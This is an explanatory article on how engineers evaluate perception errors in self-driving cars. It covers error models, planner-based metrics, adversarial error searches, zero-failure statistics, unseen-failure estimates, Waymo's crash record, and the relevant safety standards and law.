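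This experiment can only test objects that the model has detected. If the model misses a mattress, its reason won't mention one, so there is nothing to remove. A program could also check each object named in the reason against lidar data and catch an invented vehicle ahead, but this wouldn't show whether the model missed an object that the reason leaves out. A single sentence gives only the main reason for an action, so the model may have detected the object and given it little weight.

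Engineers could reverse the experiment by inserting an object into a recorded scene, in a position where the car has to react. They would run the model with and without the object and compare both outputs:

| | New reason mentions the object | New reason doesn't mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Path avoids the object | The model detected it and reacted. | The model probably detected it, but the reason doesn't show this. |
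| Path stays the same | The model detected it but didn't act on it. | The model probably missed it. |

The engineers know where the inserted object is, so they can tell that the model missed a mattress even when its explanation is "the lane is clear". They should also insert a harmless change of similar size, such as a patch of new asphalt, to check whether the model is reacting to traces of the editing.

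## Which perception errors make driving dangerous

The tests described so far, such as inserting objects and degrading images, can reveal far more perception errors than engineers can fix before release. Many of these errors would not change how the car drives. To find the ones that matter, engineers have to relate each error to the car's path and speed, which detection scores don't account for.

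### Two detectors with the same score

Suppose a test set contains ten pedestrians and 40 parked cars. Detector A finds everything except one pedestrian, who is standing in the lane ahead. Detector B finds everything except four parked cars behind the test car. Neither reports anything that isn't there, so the average precision (AP) for each class equals its recall:

| | AP, pedestrians | AP, cars | mAP |
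|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 9/10 = 0.90 | 40/40 = 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Detector B | 10/10 = 1.00 | 36/40 = 0.90 | 0.95 |

Now suppose the car is travelling at 14 m/s (50 km/h), takes half a second to react and can brake at 6 m/s². Its stopping distance in metres is

14 × 0.5 + 14²/(2 × 6) = 7 + 16.3 = 23.3

If the detector reports the pedestrian at 30 metres, the car stops with almost seven metres to spare. If detector A keeps missing her until she is 15 metres away, the car covers seven metres before it starts to brake. Braking over the remaining eight metres reduces its speed to √(14² − 2 × 6 × 8) = 10 m/s, so it hits her at 36 km/h. Detector B's four misses would matter only if the car were reversing.

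*Modeling Perception Errors Towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues, 2020) points out that standard scores also ignore how long each gap in detection lasts. The overlap between two boxes doesn't show how the car will respond to a position error either. If a box is two metres too far away, the car may brake late, but if it is two metres too near, the car may only brake early.

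### Simulating realistic errors

A perception error model lets engineers observe how errors affect driving. It takes the true list of objects from a simulator and changes it into a list that the perception system might have reported:

perceived objects = true objects + error

The planner then drives using the altered list. The simulator doesn't have to produce camera images or lidar points, which saves most of the computing time.

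Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023), in *PEM*, built and used such a model in four steps:

1. They replayed the 1,000 nuScenes scenes through the perception software of Baidu's Apollo and matched its output to the labelled objects.
2. They divided the area around the car into cells 30 degrees wide and ten metres deep, with four levels of occlusion for each.
3. For each combination, they estimated how likely the software was to detect an object, given whether it had detected it a moment earlier. They also estimated the errors in distance and direction. Where data were scarce, the estimates relied more on neighbouring cells.
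4. In a simulator, a program drew random errors from these estimates and passed the altered objects to Apollo's planner.

The third step captures the timing of errors. Let *a* be the probability that the software finds a missed object in the next frame, and *b* the probability that it loses a detected one. In the long run, it detects the object in *a*/(*a* + *b*) of the frames, and the average gap lasts 1/*a* frames. Two detectors running at ten frames a second could compare like this:

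| | *a* | *b* | Frames with a detection | Average gap | Distance covered at 14 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short gaps | 0.8 | 0.2 | 80% | 0.125 s | 1.75 m |
| Long gaps | 0.05 | 0.0125 | 80% | 2 s | 28 m |

Both have a recall of 80%, but the second detector's average gap is longer than the stopping distance calculated above.

Piazzoni and colleagues fitted three versions of their model: one for a front camera, one for lidar, and one for camera, lidar and radar together. They ran each version 500 times in three scenarios and counted how often the car came within a metre of the pedestrian or vehicle:

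| Scenario | Camera | Lidar | All sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crosses in front of the car | 99.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Slower vehicle ahead | 61.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Both | 59.0% | 0% | 0% |

In the first scenario, the camera version detected the pedestrian about as often as the other two versions, but it placed her so inaccurately that the planner did not foresee the collision. Comparing detection rates would not have revealed this error. Apollo drove more slowly when both obstacles were present, so collisions were less common than with the pedestrian alone.

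These results are only useful if the error model makes the car drive as the real detector would. Sadeghi, Rogers and colleagues (2021), in *A Step Towards Efficient Evaluation of Complex Perception Tasks in Simulation*, checked this in CARLA by running a lidar detector on simulated sensor data and comparing the driving with that produced by a learned error model:

| | Real detector | Error model | Perfect perception |
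|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions with vehicles | 60 | 63 | 23 |
| Median time between collisions | 41 s | 63 s | 471 s |
| Average share of route completed | 82% | 94% | 91% |

The error model predicted the number of collisions well but overestimated route completion. It never produced false detections, whereas the real detector sometimes misidentified street furniture as an obstacle, which disrupted the planner.

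Which errors the model includes also matters. In a smaller test, a vehicle ahead changed lanes and revealed a parked car. With either the real detector or the learned model, the car braked fully 13.5 seconds into the drive. A simpler model changed positions and speeds at random but never missed an object. With that model, the car used at most 38% of its braking power, and its path was almost the same as with perfect perception.

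The model that Piazzoni and colleagues fitted to nuScenes also omits false detections, weather, and errors in size or class. They had earlier suggested fitting separate models for conditions such as daylight and night, which would require enough labelled recordings of each. *Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) uses a simpler error model, with random jumps, measurement noise and a bias of limited size, to analyse driving systems.

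### Injecting errors at assumed rates

Engineers can also choose which errors to inject and how often. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2025) simulated a car crossing a junction without traffic lights while five other cars, all with right of way, approached from the left. The simulation ran 8,695 times without injected errors and 9,661 times with one of six kinds of error, at rates from 1% to 50%. Without injected errors, about 1% of runs ended in a collision, and the car's closest distance to another car averaged 8.62 metres.

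| Injected error | Odds of a collision, relative to no error | Reduction in average closest distance |
|---|---|---|
| Missed vehicle | 5.20 | 1.42 m |
| Blind region | 4.92 | 1.85 m |
| Rotated positions | 2.52 | 1.72 m |
| False vehicle | 2.23 | 1.60 m |
| Delayed data | 1.81 | 1.11 m |
| Distances too long or too short | 1.46 (possibly chance) | 1.52 m |

Missed vehicles raised the odds of a collision the most, but four of the other five errors reduced the average distance more. The average distance can therefore hide the few runs that end in a crash.

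The odds of a collision also depended heavily on the details of each kind of error. When the missed or false vehicle was the first in the line of traffic, the odds were 6.09 times as high as without errors. When it was the third, they were 0.24 times as high. Rotating positions by 25 degrees to the right multiplied the odds by 7.23, but rotating them to the left had no clear effect. A delay of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds, while a delay of 0.29 seconds had no clear effect. Nascimento and colleagues attribute several of these differences to the layout and traffic of this particular junction, so the ranking of errors may not apply elsewhere.

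### Measuring changes in the plan

Simulating thousands of drives takes time. Planner-based measures instead run a planner twice on the same recorded moment, first with the true objects and then with the detected ones, and compare the plans.

Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, trained a neural planner on journeys recorded in nuScenes. For each quarter of a second over about four seconds, it gives the probability that the car will be in each 30-centimetre square of the ground. If *P*ₜ(*x*) is the probability of square *x* at time *t* given the true objects, and *Q*ₜ(*x*) is the probability given the detected ones, their measure is

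PKL = sum of *P*ₜ(*x*) × log[*P*ₜ(*x*)/*Q*ₜ(*x*)] over all squares *x* and times *t*

PKL stands for planning KL-divergence, and it is 0 if the two plans are identical. To simplify, suppose there are only two squares, one where the car stops before the pedestrian and one where it drives on. With the pedestrian in the list, the planner gives these squares probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If detector A misses her, the probabilities become 0.1 and 0.9, which adds 0.9 × log 9 + 0.1 × log(1/9) = 1.76 to the PKL. Detector B's missed cars leave the probabilities unchanged and add 0.

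Philion and colleagues compared PKL with the nuScenes detection score (NDS), which combines mAP with errors in position, size, speed and other properties. They chose 75 scenes in which the two measures ranked a pair of error sets in opposite order, and asked people which set was more dangerous. The answers matched PKL's ranking in 79% of 730 responses, although some people may not have fully understood the task.

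*The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (2020) found that PKL and mAP agreed overall but differed in particular conditions. For one detector, mAP was 0.49 when the car was standing still and 0.51 when it was moving very slowly, while PKL rose from 0.13 to 1.35. PKL's planner had no information about the car's route, so it might be unable to determine which way to turn at a junction, which makes PKL less reliable in one of the places where perception errors matter most.

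A large change of plan isn't necessarily dangerous. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (Li and Yang, 2023) contrasts a long but harmless detour around a falsely detected cone with a slight change of course that makes the car hit a real one. Its measure, TIP, uses the value the planner assigns to each possible action. Suppose driving on is worth 0 if the lane is clear and −10 if the car would hit a cone, while hard braking is always worth −5. If the cone is at the roadside but the detector places it in the lane, driving on goes from 5 better than braking to 5 worse, so its advantage falls by 10. TIP compares the best action with every alternative the planner considers and takes the largest fall in its advantage.

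Ten drivers compared pairs of scenes that the measures ranked differently, and agreed with TIP over NDS in 82% of cases and over PKL in 61%. Li and Yang also measured a detector after each of 15 rounds of training. NDS tended to rise throughout, but neither TIP nor PKL improved significantly after the seventh round. A developer relying on NDS could have spent half the training on improvements that hardly affected the driving.

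How dangerous a missed obstacle is depends on the planner. Li and Yang removed a stationary obstacle from the detections of a car travelling at 14 m/s. With a planner that limited braking to 4 m/s² for comfort, the car needed about 30 metres to stop. Under the TIP metric, missing an obstacle at 30 metres was the worst case, because the car would have hit an obstacle at 20 or 25 metres even if it had detected it. With a planner that could brake at 6 m/s², the stopping distance was about 20 metres, so detecting the obstacle at 25 metres would have prevented a collision. Under PKL, missing a nearer obstacle was worse in every case. This ranking is defensible, since a car that brakes too late still hits the obstacle more slowly than one that doesn't brake at all.

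A planner update can therefore change which perception errors are dangerous. Engineers have to repeat the evaluation after each update and can't directly compare scores from different planners. They also need a planner that drives well, because if the planner ignores cyclists, the evaluation will score a missed cyclist as harmless.

### Good scores that end in a crash

Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, looked for perception output that scores as well as possible but still makes the car break a driving rule by colliding with another vehicle. They used two planners in a total of five CARLA scenarios. First they fitted an error model to BEVFusion, a detector that uses cameras and lidar, and adjusted the driving system until 100 random samples of errors caused no collision in any scenario. They then searched for errors that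 did:

1. They hid one vehicle from the planner for the whole drive to see whether the car crashed.
2. If it did, they shortened the hidden period by repeated halving to find the shortest one that still caused a crash.
3. They restored some of the missing detections at random and slightly shifted or turned the restored boxes. They kept a change only if it improved the perception score and the car still crashed.

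They scored the errors with NDS and with a variant that penalises the longest unbroken gap in detecting a vehicle. The search with the variant gave these results:

| Scenario | Missed detections | Correct detections | Average position error | NDS | NDS variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a vehicle | 63 | 410 | 0.55 m | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Following a vehicle as it overtakes | 35 | 674 | 0.05 m | 0.96 | 0.98 |
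| Overtaking with oncoming traffic | 2 | 339 | 0.21 m | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Right turn | 6 | 807 | 0.14 m | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Left turn | 1 | 383 | 0.12 m | 0.95 | 0.97 |

Most of the errors the searches found scored above the 99th percentile of BEVFusion's results on nuScenes. In the left turn, one missed detection and an average shift of 12 centimetres were enough to cause a crash. The errors occurred mainly when the car was close to the other vehicle. Some shifted that vehicle's box a little further in each frame, which caused tracking errors. A score averaged over the whole drive gives these moments no extra weight.

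The likelihood of such crashes on the road is harder to estimate. The error model gave these sequences a high likelihood, but the probability of a crash depends on how many similar sequences also cause one. When Sadeghi and colleagues changed the errors at random, crashes soon became much less common, so the dangerous sequences seem to be isolated. They could not calculate the total probability of all such sequences, so the method is better for finding weaknesses in a planner than for estimating a crash rate. Some of these crashes occurred at an NDS of 0.95 or higher, so no NDS threshold can guarantee safe driving.

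### Comparing the perceived scene with alternatives

The methods above require the true positions of objects. When those positions are unknown, engineers can still find faults by looking for disagreements between sensors, for example with a diagnostic graph. *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (Antonante, Veer and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to estimate whether such a fault matters for the car's current plan.

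Suppose the camera reports an empty lane but radar reports an obstacle. A program generates plausible scenes that contain the obstacle. It then predicts many possible futures for the perceived scene and for the plausible ones, and gives each a cost that rises with the danger of a collision. If *A* is the cost in the perceived scene and *B* the cost in a plausible one, the relative scenario risk is

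*R* = Pr(*B* > *θ* | *A* ≤ *θ*)

*R* is the probability that the plausible scene is dangerous when the perceived one appears safe. In the best-performing version, the program sets *θ* so that 99% of the perceived scene's futures have a cost of at most *θ*. If the obstacle is in the car's path, perhaps 95% of the plausible scene's futures exceed *θ*. If it is in a car park, perhaps 1% do, and the car can carry on. The program raises an alarm when it estimates with enough confidence that *R* is above 0.9.

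Antonante and colleagues ran 100 simulated scenarios with injected perception faults, including missed and false obstacles, wrong speeds and misread traffic lights. Only 24 ended in a collision.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Average warning before a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative scenario risk | 81% | 92% | 0.86 | 4.7 s |
| Collision probability | 28% | 92% | 0.43 | 4.3 s |
| Assuming both vehicles steer towards a collision | 24% | 96% | 0.39 | 7.1 s |

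All three methods caught nearly all the dangerous faults, but relative scenario risk raised only five false alarms in the 76 harmless scenarios. The method based on collision probability raised about 57, partly because it also reacts to dangers the car has perceived correctly. For example, it reacts to a vehicle cutting in even when the fault concerns a distant cyclist.

The test created the plausible scenes by adding small random errors to the true scene, such as about 20 centimetres in position, instead of getting them from a working fault detector. This made the first part of the task easy, so the results only show how well the risk estimate works once something has identified the fault and supplied a good alternative. Like a diagnostic graph, the method can't help if every sensor misses the object.

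### Objects without error data

An error model fitted to nuScenes can't give the probability of missing a mattress, because it has no data on mattresses. Piazzoni and colleagues could fill gaps in their data from neighbouring cells, since detection at 35 metres is probably similar to detection at 45. There is no similar reason to give a mattress the detection rate of a car.

Engineers can instead assume a range of rates and simulate the consequences. Suppose the car hits a mattress in 2% of simulated drives if it detects the mattress normally and in 70% if it never detects it. If *m* is the probability of never detecting it, the probability of a collision is 0.02(1 − *m*) + 0.70*m*:

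| Assumed *m* | Probability of a collision |
|---|---|
| 5% | 5.4% |
| 20% | 15.6% |
| 50% | 36.0% |
| 100% | 70.0% |

Engineers can also use the calculation in reverse to set a requirement for the detector. To keep the probability of a collision below 5%, *m* must be below about 4.4%. They can then test the real detector against that limit on a closed course.

They also have to decide whether misses are independent from frame to frame. If a detector has a 50% chance of missing a mattress in each frame, independently of the other frames, the chance of missing it for a full second at ten frames a second is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. If the detector instead detects half of all mattresses in every frame and never detects the rest, the chance is 50%. The second assumption is more realistic for an object that the network treats as road. Nascimento and colleagues simulated both intermittent errors and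 errors that lasted the whole run.

The same assumed failure rate can have different consequences in different driving conditions. In a simulation with assumed failure probabilities of 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁴, *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) found that failures did more harm on open stretches of road than at junctions when driving was fast, but the reverse when it was slow.

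Delaying detection until the car can no longer avoid the object is more useful than testing the worst case, in which the car never detects it. If an undetected object blocks the lane, a crash is almost certain, so the test would reveal little. At 14 m/s, the car in the first example has to detect a mattress at least 23.3 metres away. Sadeghi and colleagues' halving procedure could find this limit for a complete planner, without any data on how often the detector misses mattresses.

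Injecting errors in this way requires a list of objects that the planner uses, and Sadeghi and colleagues exclude end-to-end systems from their study. Even if an end-to-end network outputs a list of objects, it may compute the path from other internal values. In that case, deleting a pedestrian from the list won't affect the driving, so a dangerous error will appear harmless. Testers would instead have to insert objects into the sensor recordings and measure how close the new path comes to each object, as they can for models that explain their driving.

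## What a passed test proves

After fixing the dangerous errors they found, engineers rerun the tests, and eventually the car may pass them all. If it does, they can easily calculate an upper limit on how often the car fails, but that limit applies only to the conditions in the test. Estimating how often the car will meet something new takes a different calculation.

### No failures in *n* trials

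Let *p* be the unknown probability that the car fails a trial. If the trials are independent, the probability of passing all *n* of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A high failure rate would make a clean run unlikely, so engineers look for the value of *p* at which that probability drops to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* × log(1 − *p*) = log 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, log(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. If the true rate were higher, the test would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Engineers can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/*n*. This figure is an upper limit, not an estimate of the rate, since a perfect car would also finish the test without a failure.

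In the mattress calculation, the probability of never detecting the mattress had to be below about 4.4%. To show this with 95% confidence, engineers need 67 test drives without a miss, or 106 if the plan allows one miss. The drives also have to be independent, and 67 frames from one approach are closer to a single trial. Even 67 separate approaches to the same mattress at noon give no upper limit on the probability of missing a different mattress at dusk.

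What a passed test proves also depends on what testers count as a failure. A robotaxi that stops in front of a fire engine hasn't crashed, but Koopman and Widen (2024) point out that such cautious behaviour can increase the risk to society by delaying emergency vehicles.

### RAND's 275 million miles

In *Driving to Safety* (RAND Corporation, 2016), Kalra and Paddock applied the zero-failure limit to road deaths. The US rate in 2013 was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show that its rate is no higher, a self-driving fleet would have to drive 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸) miles, or about 275 million, without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph (40 km/h) would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

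Real fleets do have crashes, and showing that a fleet is better than human drivers takes much longer than showing it is no worse:

| Human rate per 100 million miles | Failure-free miles to show a rate no higher | Miles to show a rate 20% lower |
|---|---|---|
| 1.09 deaths | 275 million | 11 billion |
| 77 reported injuries | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| 190 reported crashes | 1.6 million | 65 million |

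The distances in the last column allow for failures during the test and give an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement of 20%. For a 5% improvement in the death rate, the distance rises to 215 billion miles.

In *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, Koopman and Wagner (2016) did a similar calculation for New York taxis, which had one fatal or serious crash per 134 million miles. Showing with 95% confidence that a self-driving car matches that rate would take 401.4 million miles without such a crash. They call even these distances optimistic, because the formula assumes that the test driving is representative and that faults occur randomly and independently.

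The calculation also holds only if the car stays the same. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, notes that every software update and every change in the surroundings may invalidate earlier experience. Suppose a fleet drives 275 million miles without a death but changes its software 49 times, at equal intervals. The current version has driven only 5.5 million miles, so its limit is 55 deaths per 100 million miles, 50 times weaker. That limit is too pessimistic if an update changed very little, but the formula doesn't measure how relevant the older miles still are. Small changes can also have large effects; Chambers (2025), in the same discussion, cites a single bad firewall rule that took down much of the internet in 2019.

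Moving to a new city weakens the result in a similar way, since cars moved from Phoenix to Minneapolis, for example, would drive in much more snow. If 1% of the 275 million miles were in snow, the limit for snow would be based on only 2.75 million miles, and would be about 109 deaths per 100 million miles. Even if the cars were 50 times as dangerous in snow as the average human driver is overall, they would have about a one-in-five chance of causing no deaths in those miles.

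Some engineers think RAND's numbers are needlessly discouraging. Derek Jones, another participant in the discussion, asked why the report assumed only 100 cars. With 100,000 cars each driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, a fleet would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years, enough to measure the death rate to within 20%. Lorenzo Strigini, a reliability researcher at City St George's, University of London, replied that RAND was asking whether to allow mass operation at all, and a fleet of 100,000 cars is already mass operation.

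Strigini prefers to ask how much the test driving should increase the confidence engineers already had in the software. Suppose the software averages either one fatal crash per billion miles or one per ten million, and it drives ten million miles without a fatal crash. If engineers initially considered the two rates equally likely, the probability that they have the safer software rises from 50% to 73%. If earlier evidence had already made them 95% sure, it rises to 98%. Most of the confidence in the second case comes from the earlier evidence, which perception tests can help provide.

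### Estimating how often something new turns up

The zero-failure limit treats all failures alike. To estimate how often a car will make a kind of error that nobody has recorded, engineers can borrow a method that Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed while breaking German ciphers. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, apply it to machine learning. If *n* is the number of events recorded so far and *f*₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once, then

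probability that the next event is of an unseen kind ≈ *f*₁/*n*

Suppose test drivers have logged 1,000 perception errors and sorted them into kinds:

| How often the kind occurred | Kinds | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| more than five times | 12 | 900 |
| two to five times | 20 | 60 |
| once | 40 | 40 |
| Total | 72 | 1,000 |

If 40 of the 1,000 errors in a log are the only ones of their kind, the estimated chance that the next error will be of a new kind is 40/1,000, or 4%. This is because if each error were put last in turn, only those 40 would be of a kind not already in the log. If the car makes one error every 500 miles, it should make a new kind of error about every 12,500 miles.

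The estimate is rough. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that its average squared error is at most about 0.62/*n*. For *n* = 1,000 errors, the estimate is typically off by up to 2.5 percentage points, so the true figure could easily be 2% or 6%.

The estimate also assumes that the errors are independent samples from the driving the car will do after release. If a detector misses one mattress in 200 successive frames and the log records 200 errors, the mattress no longer counts as a kind seen only once, and the estimate comes out too low. The log also omits errors that nobody noticed.

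The answer depends on how finely people sort the log. A turkey after a deer doesn't count as new if the log has a single kind called "animal", but it does if the log lists species. Pal and colleagues used data from wearable motion sensors with 14 kinds of activity, which became 44 combinations when they added the tilt of the sensor and 78 when they added the intensity of movement. Finer sorting leaves fewer examples of each kind and raises the estimated share of poorly covered situations. For a car, the sensible rule is probably to treat two errors as the same kind if the same repair would fix both.

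The estimate measures how often surprises occur, but not how serious they are. Of the 40 errors seen once, 39 might be cases where the car slowed down for a plastic bag, and the other might be a failure to detect a child in a costume. The estimate counts both kinds of error equally. Pal and colleagues define a second measure that multiplies the probability of each poorly covered situation by a weight for its consequences. This works for a known combination such as a wheelchair in fog, because people can judge how bad an error there would be, but nobody can assign a weight to a situation they haven't thought of.

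Engineers who stop testing once the estimated chance of a new kind of failure is low enough may stop too early, because the estimate moves up and down by chance. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) constructed an upper limit that holds at every point in the test simultaneously, with 95% confidence, so testers can check it as often as they like. They tried it on recorded sessions of AI coding agents, with failures sorted into 538 kinds. It took 3,045 sessions on average to show that the chance of a new kind of failure in the next session was below 10%. When they used a cheap automatic labeller and occasionally checked it against the true labels, they needed only 896 true labels but 8,943 sessions.

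The method can also correct for test conditions that differ from those after release, if the difference is known. Suppose it rains on 10% of the trips the cars will make, but testers did half their driving in rain. A new kind of error in rain then gets a weight of 10/50 = 0.2, and one in dry weather gets a weight of 90/50 = 1.8. Testers can't calculate such a weight for an object that nobody knew to look for.

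Coding agents differ from cars, and a 10% chance of a new failure on each trip would be far too high for a robotaxi. Li and colleagues also explain that no one can set a useful limit on the chance of a new failure before seeing any data, because failures might be spread over so many kinds that nearly every one is new, however long the test has run.

### When fixing each error barely helps

Philip Koopman has argued for years that roads may be like this. His *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) warns that a "heavy tail" of surprises, meaning a huge number of individually rare events, could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety by test-driving cars and fixing the failures that turn up.

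The arithmetic is simple. Suppose a car makes ten dangerous errors per million miles. In one version of the world there are ten kinds of error, each occurring once per million miles. In another there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per ten billion miles. Engineers fix each kind completely the first time it occurs:

| Miles driven | Errors per million miles, ten kinds | Errors per million miles, 100,000 kinds |
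|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 million | 3.7 | 9.999 |
| 3 million | 0.5 | 9.997 |
| 100 million | 0 | 9.9 |

In the second world, engineers would have fixed almost 1,000 kinds of error after 100 million miles and reduced the total by 1%. They could distinguish the two worlds early on with Good and Turing's estimate, which is the share of logged errors whose kind has occurred just once. If they drove three million miles without fixing anything, they would log about 30 errors. With ten kinds of error, only one or two would have occurred just once, so the estimate would be about 5%. With 100,000 kinds, nearly every error would be the only one of its kind, and the estimate would be close to 100%.

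Koopman adds in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that many surprises are new combinations of ordinary things. For example, a person resting a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign is a pedestrian who may cross, but if the person is holding the sign on a loose pole, they are a road worker and the car has to wait until the sign turns. As with the truck carrying traffic lights, detecting every object correctly isn't enough.

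Retraining may also fail to fix a known error. Koopman cites a March 2026 report that a school district tried unsuccessfully to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. He suspects that end-to-end training makes unwanted behavior hard to remove, but says the cause is not yet clear. He thinks robotaxi companies already rely on remote staff to handle situations the software can't. That works only if the car can detect when it needs help, and machine learning tends to be overconfident in these situations.

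### The case for generalisation

The table assumes that fixing one kind of error does nothing for the others. Developers of newer systems dispute this. Ed Olson, chief executive of the self-driving company May Mobility, agrees that collecting every rare case won't work, because "the long tail is so darn long". But he told Tech Brew that a system that can reason about how people and the world behave needs much less data, just as a 16-year-old can handle situations that no driving lesson covered. Jeremy Carlson, an analyst at S&P Global Mobility, expects end-to-end models to provide some of this flexibility.

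How much this helps depends on how many related kinds of error each fix also repairs. If every fix in the second world also repaired 99 others, the rate after 100 million miles would be 3.7 per million miles instead of 9.9. So the disagreement is largely about how many situations a car learns to handle from one example, which nobody has measured.

The best evidence for generalisation is Waymo's crash record. Through June 2026 its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver, and Waymo compares their crashes with those expected of human drivers in the same areas. Some of these counts follow from the rates it publishes:

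| Crashes with | Waymo | Expected of human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| a serious injury or death | about 3 | about 58 | −95% |
| any reported injury | about 182 | about 1,023 | −82% |
| an injury to a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | −93% |
| an injury to a cyclist | 9 | 65 | −86% |

Three serious crashes are few enough for chance to matter. But even if the long-run average for this distance were nearly nine, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval, the rate would still be about 85% lower than the human one. The count includes crashes of every kind, foreseen or not, so it would be much higher if unfamiliar situations were causing serious crashes at anything like the human rate on these streets.

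Waymo's record has also held up in cities it added later, with 0.52 injury crashes per million miles in Austin and 0.81 in Atlanta, compared with 0.56 in Phoenix and 0.86 in Los Angeles. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Waymo prepares for each city before carrying passengers there.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, made its own comparison of Waymo's cars and human drivers, using about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Researchers read the crash reports and kept only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The study's abstract,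 *Rise of the machines*, limits the results to the driverless vehicles studied, so they don't show how safe another company's cars are.

Waymo's comparison excludes freeways and combines results from all its software versions. It also has no separate result for deaths, which Waymo says would require more miles to detect a difference. The total mileage is close to RAND's 275 million miles, but RAND's calculation applies only to a fleet with no deaths and unchanging software.

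Waymo's recalls in the same year support Koopman's side. Its cars drove into flooded streets and closed freeway lanes, and they kept entering closed lanes after a software update meant to prevent it. These incidents hardly affect the crash comparison, partly because few of them hurt anyone and partly because the comparison excludes freeways. The cars can avoid most of the crashes that people have and still have particular weaknesses that testing before release didn't remove.

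On present evidence, the strongest version of the heavy-tail argument looks wrong for the city streets where Waymo drives. Any remaining surprises there have not cancelled out the cars' advantage in ordinary traffic. But this evidence came from hundreds of millions of driverless miles, so it was not available before the first release. It also cannot rule out a very rare event that would hurt many people at once. Waymo treats the comparison as a check after deployment and uses a separate process to decide whether new software is ready.

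### What the standards require of perception tests

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise even though nothing in the car is broken. Its subject is the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). *Evaluating Causal Effects of SOTIF Triggering Conditions* (Neurohr, 2023) quotes the definition of this term as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazardous behaviour "related to functional insufficiencies". A detector that works as designed but can't find a pedestrian in low sun has such an insufficiency. The low sun is a triggering condition, a feature of the situation that sets off the hazardous behaviour.

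The standard sorts scenarios in two ways, by whether they are hazardous and by whether developers know about them:

| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Not hazardous | the car stops for a pedestrian in daylight | an odd scene that nobody has tested and the car would handle |
| Hazardous | the car fails to detect heavy smoke in a test | a mattress that the detector treats as road, which nobody has tested |

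Developers have to reduce both hazardous groups until the remaining risk is acceptable. For the known group, they look for triggering conditions, test the sensors and software under them, and improve the system or restrict where it drives. *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023) describes the standard's aids, including a starting list of scenario factors and methods for tracing causes. A hazard checklist like CV-HAZOP serves the same purpose.

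Developers have to search for unknown hazards, for example through long drives and randomised simulation. Each hazard they find moves into the known group, but they can never find them all. *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties* (2023) concludes that a system operating in an open environment can never completely disregard what its model leaves out. The standard therefore leaves developers to set and justify a target for the remaining risk, rather than supplying one number for every car. They can use the zero-failure limit to do this. Putze (2023), in *Towards a Quantitative SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, examined what the standard requires or merely suggests about such calculations, and proposed improvements.

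UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case. *Quick Look At Redefining Safety* (Koopman, 2025) defines this as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific environment. For perception, developers might argue that the car detects pedestrians early enough to stop. They would support this with recall at the stopping distance, tests in rain and at night, and a reason to think the test images represent the roads where the car will drive.

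The standard lists topics that the case must cover, including sensors, perception and machine learning, but it sets no pass mark for recall and no number of test miles. It also requires developers to keep measuring after release whether their claims hold. If the case assumes one new kind of error per 12,500 miles and the fleet encounters one every 2,000, the developers have to revise the case. A well-written case can still rest on poor tests, so the quality of the assessment depends heavily on whether the assessor knows enough to object.

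ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI components in road vehicles. It is a "publicly available specification", which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. It treats data as part of the design, so developers have to specify what the training and test data should contain, check for gaps, keep the test data separate, and trace the component's safety requirements to evidence. For a detector, they have to ask whether the data include enough wheelchairs at dusk, as well as whether the average score is high. The check for gaps still starts from a description, written by people, of what the data should contain.

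### What the law requires before release

None of the legal rules described here prescribes a fixed test for novel inputs. In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards, which cover things like brakes, lights and airbags. NHTSA can act later if it finds a defect, but federal law does not require approval of an automated driving system's perception before release. Koopman (2023), in *Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman*, told Congress that the regulations placed no meaningful limits on companies' ability to develop fully autonomous vehicles.

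The closest thing to a federal perception test is a 2024 standard for automatic emergency braking in ordinary cars. It tests cars with a dummy car and pedestrian dummies in set positions, by day and at night. It also checks for needless braking, for instance at a steel plate in the road. Every manufacturer knows these objects in advance, so the test measures how reliably a car handles familiar objects.

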